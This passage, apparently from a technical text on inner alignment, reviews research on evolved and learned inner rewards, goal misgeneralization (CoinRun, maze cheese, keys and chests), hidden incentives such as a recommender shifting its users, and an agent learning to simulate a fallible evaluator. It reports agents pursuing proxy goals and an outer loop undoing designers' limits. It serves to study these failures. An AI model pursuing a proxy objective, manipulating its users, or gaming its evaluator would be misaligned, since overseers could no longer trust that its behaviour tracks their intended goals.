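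The standard Quake points show why this slower process is useful. An agent gets 1 point for picking up the flag and 6 more for capturing it. Picking up the flag ten times and losing it every time therefore earns 10 points, while picking it up once and capturing it earns only 7, even though that one capture may win the match. An inner learner that pursues points could settle on the losing style. When match results decide which tables survive, a table that encourages this style should tend to disappear.

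To find out what the evolved tables contributed, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents with parts of the method removed. One test was a simplified game called fetch, in which two copies of an agent collected flags without opponents on maps they had never seen. The averages come from ten thousand matches:

| Training | Source of the rewards | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| One agent playing against itself | Standard Quake points | 9 |
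| Population of agents | Standard Quake points | 14 |
| Population of agents | Evolved tables | 23 |
| Population, with an added two-speed memory | Evolved tables | 37 |

The clean comparison is between the groups with 14 and 23 flags, which differed only in where their rewards came from. However, Fetch measures navigation and teamwork, whereas the outer reward was for winning against opponents.

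In full matches, the complete system did far better than the simpler ones. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports results as Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. Random play has a rating of 500, and the complete system reached nearly 1,600. A single agent that trained against itself on the standard points peaked below strong human players, and one that trained on wins and losses alone stayed close to random play. The systems differ in population, memory and rewards all at once, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the rewards.

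In a tournament with 40 human players, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. Fast reactions were only part of the reason, since strong human players still won only 21% of the time against agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds.

The evolved reward tables also changed in a way that fits the correction premise. Early in training, the agents gave a large reward to picking up the opponents' flag. Jaderberg and colleagues found that this reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The agents also defended their home base more often towards the end. A plausible reading is that rewarding flag pickups was a good guide for beginners, and that match results pushed the tables towards defence once all the agents could attack.

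This is the best engineered case of a slow learner keeping a fast one aligned, but the designers had made the job easier. They built the inner learner themselves, chose the 13 events and decided in advance which were good and which were bad. Evolution's 20% changes could not flip the sign of an event's value, so they could alter how much an agent valued tagging opponents but could not make it value being tagged. An inner learner that arises by itself in a network's activations has no such limits on its objective, and researchers cannot read that objective from a table.

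The agents also had a weakness that training on match results had not removed. Two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents on one complex map that the researchers had kept out of training. After six hours of practice, the testers won consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them. When every game was on a new random map, as in training, the testers won only 25%, even after twelve hours of practice.

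In training, an agent rarely if ever met opponents who had spent hours studying its routes on a single map, so the outer learner had little incentive to make those routes less predictable. There is no evidence that the agents had stopped pursuing captures, so this was a failure of skill rather than of inner alignment. But it shows that a system can score very well on its training distribution and still lose consistently in situations that were rare or absent in training.

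None of the 13 numbers was a reward for winning the match. The outer learner scored agents only on wins, but it got the best results by giving them other goals, because agents that pursued the win directly had learned nothing.

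## Would the outer learner choose an inner objective that differs from its own reward?

Choosing rewards for the Capture the Flag agents is one case of a general problem. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem as finding the reward that a particular learner should pursue to do best by a given measure of success. That reward often differs from the measure itself.

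This threat to inner alignment differs from the case of the player who followed flashes instead of payouts, which survived because training did not distinguish the two objectives. Here the outer learner does distinguish them, and it selects an inner objective that differs from its own reward because that objective scores higher on the reward.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues define the best inner reward, r*, as

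r* = arg max over r in R of E[ F(h) ], with e drawn from P and h from ⟨A(r), e⟩.

A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its limitations. R is the set of reward functions the agent could learn from, r is one of them, and A(r) is the agent learning from r. The environment e is drawn from a distribution P. The history h records everything the agent observes and does in its lifetime, and ⟨A(r), e⟩ is the distribution of histories when A(r) lives in e. F(h) is the outer reward for the whole lifetime, which Singh and colleagues call fitness. The formula gives the r with the highest average F.

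The search over r is the outer learner, and A is the inner learner. A adapts to increase r, the inner objective, regardless of the effect on F, the outer reward. In these experiments A is a hand-written algorithm and r is a short formula, so we can compare r with F directly.

R always includes the reward that restates F, such as 1 point per meal when F counts meals, so the best inner reward can't do worse than the outer one. A different inner reward can help only when an agent learning from the outer reward gets less of it than the best possible behaviour would, for example because the agent's life is too short or its model of the world is wrong.

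### Boxes

In the first experiment, the agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with four rooms and a box in two of the corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the food stays for one step and then escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. F is the number of meals in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The boxes stay in place for a lifetime but may be in different corners in the next.

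The agent learned by Q-learning, and Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on it. Each function assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. The table compares the best one they found with the best one that depended only on eating:

| Agent | Boxes | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| just fed | both open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
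| just fed | one open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| hungry | one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| hungry | one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| hungry | both open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| hungry | both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| hungry | one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |

A box is half-open just after the agent opens it, so the best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes, which doesn't increase F by itself. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running is better because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the walk to the other box. Singh and colleagues chose the closing rate to make this true. The experiment therefore shows that an outer learner can find such a reward function, but not how often one exists.

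The small penalty for hunger in the last column also affects how the agent learns, although it doesn't change which behaviour is best. The agent's estimates start close to zero and, without the penalty, stay there until the first meal, so they give it little guidance. The penalty soon makes every action the agent tries look slightly worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores. Two rewards with the same best behaviour can therefore lead to different amounts of food within one lifetime.

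In a second version, lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward again scored opening a box while hungry higher than the other hungry states (−0.01 compared with −0.05). The agents spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, so they had learned how to open them by the time food appeared. Some other rewards kept both boxes open even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat. Selection by F therefore favoured opening boxes only to the extent that it led to more meals.

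### Worms

The gain from a different inner reward was much larger in the second experiment. The agent lives in a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's location. It plans with a model based on counts of what followed each action in each situation, which doesn't record which corridors the agent has already checked.

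The possible rewards combined food with novelty:

r = β_F × (1 after a meal, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c).

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, so the second term is larger for actions it hasn't taken recently. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps:

| Inner reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
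| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent that learned from the outer reward did far worse than random movement. Its model predicted food where it had eaten before, although the next worm always appeared somewhere else, so the agent got stuck in the corridor. The novelty term drove it out. A bonus that left the agent's best plan unchanged would not have helped, because under this faulty model the best plan for getting food kept it stuck.

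The weights put the inner objective far from the outer reward. An action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, for novelty alone, while a meal adds only 0.147. Most of this agent's reward therefore comes from novelty, yet it eats almost seven times as many worms as the random one, so coupling can be strong even when the inner objective mostly rewards something else.

### What changes when the agent's limits are loosened

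Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how this depends on the agent's limits. They call an agent bounded when limits on its computation, memory or model keep it from the best possible behaviour. In one experiment, the agent in the worm world could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The food could be up to eight planning steps away. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best mixture of food and novelty rewards.

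At planning depth 0 the agent moved at random whatever its reward, so no inner reward could help. At depth 8 and above, the plain food reward already produced the best behaviour. At depths in between, the novelty term helped a great deal, because a short-sighted agent far from the worm otherwise had no reason to go one way rather than another. In some cases the better reward improved behaviour as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

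When the agent couldn't see the worm, a better memory helped more than a better reward. Over 200,000 steps, an agent that kept track of which corridors it had checked, and planned accordingly, ate 0.1153 worms per step, compared with 0.0745 for the forgetful agent with the best inner reward.

The best inner reward can also compensate for a specific flaw in the agent's model. In another grid, two locations inside a dark room looked the same to the agent. With the food reward alone, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other, and it ate only 0.0138 worms per step. The best inner reward penalised the agent for going where its model made errors, so it walked around the room and ate 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. Nearly the same reward worked in a grid where a fan blew the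 agent away from the food, which its model also misrepresented. With the reward chosen for the dark room, the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0335 for the food reward.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would need no separate inner reward, and that the benefit of one shrinks as agents improve. This is encouraging if the outer learner chooses the inner reward again each time the agent improves, but less so if the old reward stays in place.

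An invented example shows the difference. In lifetimes of 100 steps, a weak learner gathers 40 units of food when it learns from food alone, and 80 when it also receives a novelty bonus. A stronger learner finds food without any such encouragement, and the bonus only distracts it:

| Learner | Food without the bonus | Food with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 80 |
| Strong | 100 | 80 |

An outer learner that trains only weak learners selects the bonus, which doubles the outer reward from 40 to 80. If a fraction s of the lifetimes belong to strong learners, the average outer reward is 40(1 − s) + 100s = 40 + 60s without the bonus and 80 with it. The bonus therefore gives a higher average until strong learners make up two-thirds of the lifetimes. Up to that point, an outer learner that has to use one reward for all of them keeps the bonus, which lowers every strong learner's outer reward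 by 20 units.

Now suppose the weak learner becomes strong after the outer learner has stopped. Food stays at 80, so someone who tracks only the outer reward sees nothing go wrong. But if the strong learner is better at getting the reward it learns from, its total of food and bonus has gone up, and the whole increase must come from the novelty bonus. This counts as decoupling even though the outer reward hasn't fallen. The missing 20 units of food show up only in comparison with a strong learner that has no bonus.

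The experiments by Sorg and colleagues show that the best reward depends on the agent's limits. They chose a new reward at each planning depth, so they didn't measure how much a stronger agent loses by keeping a weaker agent's reward. That loss could be very small, as it was when the reward for the dark room was reused in the windy grid.

### Inner rewards learned by gradient

Trying out thousands of reward functions works only when each one is a handful of numbers. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the search with a gradient. Their inner reward comes from a recurrent network with weights η, which reads the agent's whole history so far and outputs a reward at each step. The agent's policy has its own weights θ. At the start of each lifetime the policy is random, and ordinary reinforcement learning then improves it using only the inner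 reward. Across lifetimes, the outer learner adjusts η to raise the total outer reward. Its gradient is

∇J(η) = E[ G_life × ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) × ∇_η θ ].

The last factor describes how the policy's weights would have differed if the inner reward had been slightly different. The middle factor describes how this difference in weights would have changed the probability of action a in state s. G_life is the outer reward from that step to the end of the lifetime. Together they strengthen the inner rewards that taught the agent actions that were followed by a lot of outer reward.

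What the network learned depended on the tasks. In Empty Rooms, a hidden goal stayed in one place throughout a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return there. Two standard hand-designed curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration even after that. In Key-Box, the agent had to fetch a key, worth nothing in itself, before it could open a box and collect the outer reward. Agents that learned from the outer reward alone never learned to open the box, but agents with the learned reward did.

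In a third task, the inner reward opposed the outer one. Objects A and C were worth 1 and −1, and swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward became negative for the object that was still worth 1. This made the agent less committed to its current choice, so it adapted faster when the values swapped. The outer learner had found a reward that punished the best available action because this produced more outer reward over a whole lifetime. If the values never swapped, the same punishment would only reduce outer reward.

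The learned rewards also worked for agents that hadn't taken part in training. Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down in some agents' controls, gave other agents four extra diagonal moves, and replaced the original learning algorithm with Q-learning. In each case, new agents could still learn from the old reward, because it depends on what happens in the world rather than on which action the agent chooses. The recurrent learner from Duan's and Wang's groups did better on the original tasks but did poorly with the reversed controls.

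This makes a learned reward a more durable way to carry an objective than a learned policy. That durability can help or hurt alignment. A new learner can safely adopt a reward that is well coupled to the outer one, but if the reward compensates for a weakness of the old learners, the new learner inherits that compensation too. The new agents in these tests had different controls or algorithms, but the tests were not designed to make them much stronger, so they provide little evidence about the second case.

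### Why the outer gradient stops early

The factor ∇_η θ takes the most computation. The policy's weights depend on every earlier update, and each of those updates used the inner reward. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of η back through the entire lifetime, which can involve thousands of updates. Zheng and colleagues trace it through only five updates.

In Empty Rooms, each update used eight steps of experience, so the chain covered 40 steps. An episode could last 100 steps, and a lifetime contained 200 episodes. To account for what came after the chain, the researchers trained another network to predict the remaining outer reward from the history so far. They found these predictions crucial for learning rewards whose benefits extended across episodes.

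The outer learner therefore chose the inner reward partly from the outer reward it had received and partly from a forecast. When an inner reward's benefits appear only after hundreds of updates, the outer learner judges it mainly by that forecast, and a wrong forecast can lead it to favour the wrong inner reward. The outer learner may thus favour inner rewards whose benefits appear soon, even when the official score covers a whole lifetime.

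### Lifetime and episode

The score that the outer learner maximises matters too. Zheng and colleagues compared an outer learner that maximised the return of a lifetime with one that maximised the return of an episode. Maximising lifetime return led to better results in three of the four task families, including Random ABC. In Random ABC, each lifetime has 50 episodes, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects. For each lifetime, the program gives the objects fixed values, drawing A's uniformly from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5.

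These numbers show why the span of the score matters. Before the agent has tried anything, A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25. An outer learner that scores each episode separately gains nothing by sending the agent to A, which is worth 0.25 less than C on average. An agent that always goes to C collects 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 over its lifetime, ignoring discounting.

Now suppose that the agent tries A once, tries C once, and then keeps going to whichever was better. For a given value c of C, the better of the two is worth (1 + c)²/4 on average. Averaged over c from 0 to 0.5, that is about 0.396. The whole lifetime yields

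0 + 0.25 + 48 × 0.396 ≈ 19.3,

which is over 50% more. An outer learner that scores lifetimes can therefore favour an inner reward that sends the agent to A. The network that Zheng and colleagues trained on lifetimes did this. In one of their examples, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The inner reward encouraged the agent to visit A in the first episode, C in the second, and A again in the third.

### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

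Designers don't always want a longer span. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive later. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its readers better or by driving away those who are hard to predict. It has an incentive to drive readers away whenever doing so would raise its accuracy. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and experience, for instance because the algorithm ignores later effects.

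To test when such incentives stop being hidden, the researchers had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. At every step it either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on this action and the previous one:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. The designers wanted a short-sighted agent, since such an agent has no reason to manipulate its own future. They set the discount factor to zero so that the agent learned only from the immediate reward. As intended, it almost always learned to defect.

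They then added an outer loop of population-based training, similar to the copying scheme in Capture the Flag. It ran many of these learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The inner algorithm and the rewards stayed the same. With large populations and frequent copying, many agents now cooperated. A repeat defector earns −1/2 while a steady cooperator earns 0, so the cooperator survives and gets copied.

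The number of steps the outer score covers partly explains this. Over T steps, constant cooperation gives up T/2 in reward and gains T − 1, so it scores T/2 − 1 more than constant defection. Defection wins if T is 1, the two tie if T is 2, and cooperation wins if T is greater than 2. Krueger and colleagues used an outer loop that maximised the summed reward of the last T steps, and they saw cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

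Population-based training produced cooperation even when it scored agents on a single step. The researchers suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and therefore has a good score. Even without an outer loop, a Q-learning agent with a zero discount factor ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially chosen starting point.

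Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates in one copy, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive there, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's standing in the population. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

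Context swapping failed in a simulated news service. Ten types of users chose among ten types of articles, and a recommender learned to predict their clicks. The simulation was built so that showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but so did shifts in who used the service and what they liked. At equal accuracy, the outer loop was associated with larger shifts among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time and smaller shifts among the rest. Context swapping had no significant effect on the shifts. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment grow different over time, so a recommender moved from one copy to another meets users who need different recommendations.

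By the definitions used here, the prisoner's dilemma result is a success for inner alignment. The designers gave the inner learner a short-sighted objective, and the outer loop brought its behaviour closer to what the outer score favoured, much as Sotala expected. But the designers preferred the short-sighted behaviour. A slow outer learner can therefore undo a limit that designers deliberately built into the fast one, without any change to the reward.

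### Learning rules that no one wrote

In all these experiments, people wrote the inner learning algorithm, and the outer learner influenced it through rewards or by copying successful learners. In more recent work, the outer learner finds the algorithm too. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. obtained a complete update rule from toy environments, and it also worked to some extent on Atari games. The rule included its own alternative to a value function, the estimate of future reward that most hand-written algorithms use. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues represented the agent's objective as a neural network and used an outer gradient to shape it while the agent was learning.

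Oh et al. (2025) scaled this approach up at Google DeepMind, in work published in *Nature*. They trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment. All the agents shared a single "meta-network", which took in their rewards and predictions and determined how their policies should change. The outer gradient adjusted the meta-network to improve the agents' performance. They then used the rule discovered on 57 Atari games to train new agents in two other families of environments that had played no part in its discovery. They also tested a second version, discovered on 103 environments, on other games such as NetHack and Sokoban. Overall, the discovered rules outperformed many existing algorithms, and using more environments during discovery made them stronger.

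The agents also made predictions to which the researchers had assigned no meaning. Oh and colleagues later found that these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's choices would soon be. They are much harder to interpret than the inner reward in the box experiment, which seven numbers fully specify. The agents still receive the environment's reward, but what their updates tend to increase depends on a network that also uses these predictions.

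The discovered rule continued to work for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used to find it. This is evidence against the worry that an outer learner's choices always stop being useful once the inner learner outgrows them. But the larger agents might still do better with a different rule. The strong learner in the invented example also did well with its old bonus, and finding out how much the bonus hurt its performance required running the same learner without it. The equivalent test here would be to discover a new rule using the larger agents and compare the two rules.

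## What happens when training rewards fit more than one inner objective?

Training can favor an inner objective that differs from the outer reward if it earns more reward than one that matches. Such an objective can also persist if it earns exactly the same reward, as it did for the bandit player who followed flashes of light. In that case the training rewards fit several inner objectives equally well, which is called underdetermination.

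*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's weights can both score well in training and still behave differently in new situations. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others.

### Learning without seeing the reward

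Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* gives a nearly formal definition of inner misalignment. Leike starts from the design used by Duan's group but removes the reward from the network's input, so only the outer learner receives it. The network still observes the results of its actions. He calls this "rewardless" meta-reinforcement learning.

To improve within a task, such a network has to estimate from its observations how well it is doing. Its weights must therefore contain some representation of the reward function, usually one that is hard to find or read. Leike calls the network misaligned if this representation doesn't match the desired reward function on the tasks it is given after training.

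His example is a bandit whose arms return a list of numbers, o, instead of a reward. The hidden reward is r = f(o), where f is a fixed function. Suppose the list has two numbers and the reward equals the first. In training, the two numbers are always equal. One arm gives (1, 1) with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each gives (0, 0) the rest of the time. After training, one arm always gives (1, 0) and the other always gives (0, 1).

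| What the player follows | Reward per 100 pulls in training | Reward per 100 pulls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The first number, by stay-or-switch | 81.7 | 99.5 |
| The second number, by stay-or-switch | 81.7 | 0.5 |
| Nothing (random pulls) | 50 | 50 |

The player who follows the second number still learns quickly. It finds the arm that gives (0, 1) by the second pull and stays there, earning 0 from then on.

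A network could also give some weight to both numbers, estimating the reward as w₁o₁ + w₂o₂. In training this estimate is exact whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, but afterwards the network prefers the right arm only if w₁ is larger than w₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that training fits the estimate directly to the reward and changes each weight in proportion to its input. The inputs are equal, so both weights change by the same amount and their difference stays the same. A network that starts at (0, 0.2) ends at (0.4, 0.6) and later picks the wrong arm. More training won't help, because the estimate has no error left to correct.

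Now suppose the second number reaches the network three times as large, as a brighter light might. If both weights start at zero, training ends with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The network then values (1, 0) at 0.1 and (0, 1) at 0.9, because the 1 in (0, 1) reaches it as a 3. The more conspicuous feature gets nearly all the value, although both features predicted reward equally well.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a learner with its own reward function and tested it after removing the real reward. Their agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid, where a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. There was a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward but none for turning. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square, since moving now brought only penalties. Another learner had trained a separate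 network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it kept learning from those predictions. It reached the square as often as agents that still had a caregiver. It also adapted to grids with five obstacles instead of one about as well as a learner with the real rewards.

When the predictor had trained on only a twelfth of the data, however, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell, because the agent had learned to walk in loops that the predictor scored highly. This is a simple form of decoupling, but Rong and Kleiman-Weiner designed the predictor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a network develops such a reward function on its own.

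The same ambiguity can arise in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher behaved correctly on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when it was asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to answer once it had all the values. The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something before you answer".

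### When the inner learner can see the reward

Duan's and Wang's groups gave their networks the most recent reward as an input. A player that applies the stay-or-switch rule to the reward itself earns 99.5 in the second half of Leike's bandit, however the other numbers change. If the designers start rewarding something else, the player's behaviour adapts within a few pulls, without any change to the weights.

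But this player may be pursuing the number on its input rather than the score that the outer learner uses. The two are identical in training, so the outer learner's updates don't distinguish between these objectives. If a fault later makes the input show 1 for the wrong arm, a player pursuing the input number will settle on that arm, and the outer reward will fall.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on feedback from a fallible evaluator may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. If the outer reward is still the evaluator's verdict, an agent that predicts the evaluator's mistakes is inner aligned, and the failure is one of outer alignment.

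A network can also receive the reward and fail to act on it. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and received its past reward as an input. In training it often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it could recall a demonstration long after the partner had left. The agent therefore learned something new in each episode and kept it in memory, as an inner learner does.

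Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collecting penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, so it did better when it lost its skill than when it used that skill to follow the wrong partner.

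In training, partners always knew the way, so following one never led to a run of penalties, and the outer learner never had a chance to reward the agent for abandoning a bad partner. The designers never rewarded following itself, but they trained the network to predict the partner's position, which probably made the partner more prominent. Shah and colleagues found this failure in an existing agent, whereas they designed many of their other examples to produce a failure.

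### Coins, corners and keys

The best-known experiments are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. The agents were small networks without memory that played simple video games, so nothing in them learned during an episode, and Langosco and colleagues say that the work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The experiments are evidence about which objective training produces when several fit the rewards.

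In CoinRun, the agent gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it hit coins only by accident.

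A mouse trained in mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner likewise went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on position. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way.

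In the last game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each opening used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key allowed one more opening. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because they came up more often than chest openings, much as rewards for opening boxes helped Singh and colleagues' agents.

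The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which guided the actor's training by estimating future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall where levels normally ended, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. Scholl had worried that an inner learner might pursue its own estimate of reward instead of the reward, but this actor followed neither the reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

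### How many telling cases training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined how rare such levels can be before training stops removing the wrong goal in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy as well as possible and still fall clearly short on the true goal.

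Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at that policy. For example, if ε = 0.01, misplacing the cheese in one of every 100 mazes is not enough to rule it out. This shows only that a proxy-pursuing policy can meet the stopping condition, not that training will find one.

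In the experiments, agents given ordinary training with the cheese mostly in one corner kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was about the same for keys and chests. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach the agent to go to the cheese. In the corner maze, 1% was also enough with training methods that replay the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. However, methods that only replay levels can't help if no level that distinguishes the two goals ever comes up.

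### Shifts that the agent causes itself

An agent may have to succeed before it reaches a situation that reveals which objective it learned. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples, worth 1 point each, while monsters chased them. Being caught cost a point, and shields destroyed monsters. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered periods without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

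Leike gives the example of a language model that learns to play new board games from their rules and then drives some of its human opponents away with toxic language. Those who remain may invent different games whose winning conditions the model misunderstands. He proposes to keep retraining the model on the new tasks with a trustworthy reward.

Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows what can happen when training never stops. An agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped, on a grid with room for ten trees. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more points. As it improved, it cleared most of the grids, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave the last trees standing. When the researchers set the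 chance of regrowth on an empty grid to zero, the trees never came back. It is debatable whether the agent had the wrong goal or hadn't yet learned how trees grow. Either way, the outer learner was running with a correct reward and still didn't correct the agent in time to prevent the damage.

### What earlier training leaves behind

These older experiments show that a proxy can win, but give little basis for predicting which one will. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. They then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

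Most of these choices had never come up in training, yet they were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. Excluding near ties, they could use these scores to predict, for 89.73% of new pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the line and the gem, but there were exceptions. An agent trained on red diamonds mainly sought red things, whereas one trained on red crosses mainly sought crosses.

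Goals from the first stage often survived the second. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows why. Let an object's value be the sum of the weights for its colour and shape, and let training raise both weights equally until the goal is worth 1:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
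| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the agent values blue diamonds as much as before, because no maze in the second stage contained one and so the old preference never reduced its reward. In the third row, red was already worth 0.5 when the second stage began. Only half the value was left to learn, so the cross got half the weight it would otherwise have had. The real agents showed both patterns. In this simplified version, the third agent would even prefer its old goal, the red diamond (worth 1.25), to the red cross (worth 1).

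The full model, which also allows some features to be more conspicuous than others, predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases. The figure was 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage and 87.10% for one that used both stages but not their order. The study used one type of network and one training algorithm, with a single run for each training history, so its findings about shapes and colours may not carry over to other systems.

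Sotala expected the outer learner to reshape an inner learner whose behaviour no longer earned enough reward, and Brown and Young's agents did learn their new goals. But training removes an old objective only to the extent that keeping it reduces reward, so an objective that doesn't reduce reward now may remain and matter again later.

### Could any learner have known?

It seems unfair to expect an agent that has seen only yellow lines to know whether to look for yellow things or for lines, and Leike also finds this in a way unreasonable. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a simpler maze and called the goal ambiguous, since the agent has misgeneralized only if the designer meant it to look for the line.

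This is right about blame, but it doesn't cover every case. The agents that hoarded shields had earned reward for apples and never for shields. The agent with the misleading partner received its penalties as an input. Agents kept heading for the corner even when a few per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In these cases the information was available, but ignoring it had reduced reward too little in training, or the agent had never had to use it that way.

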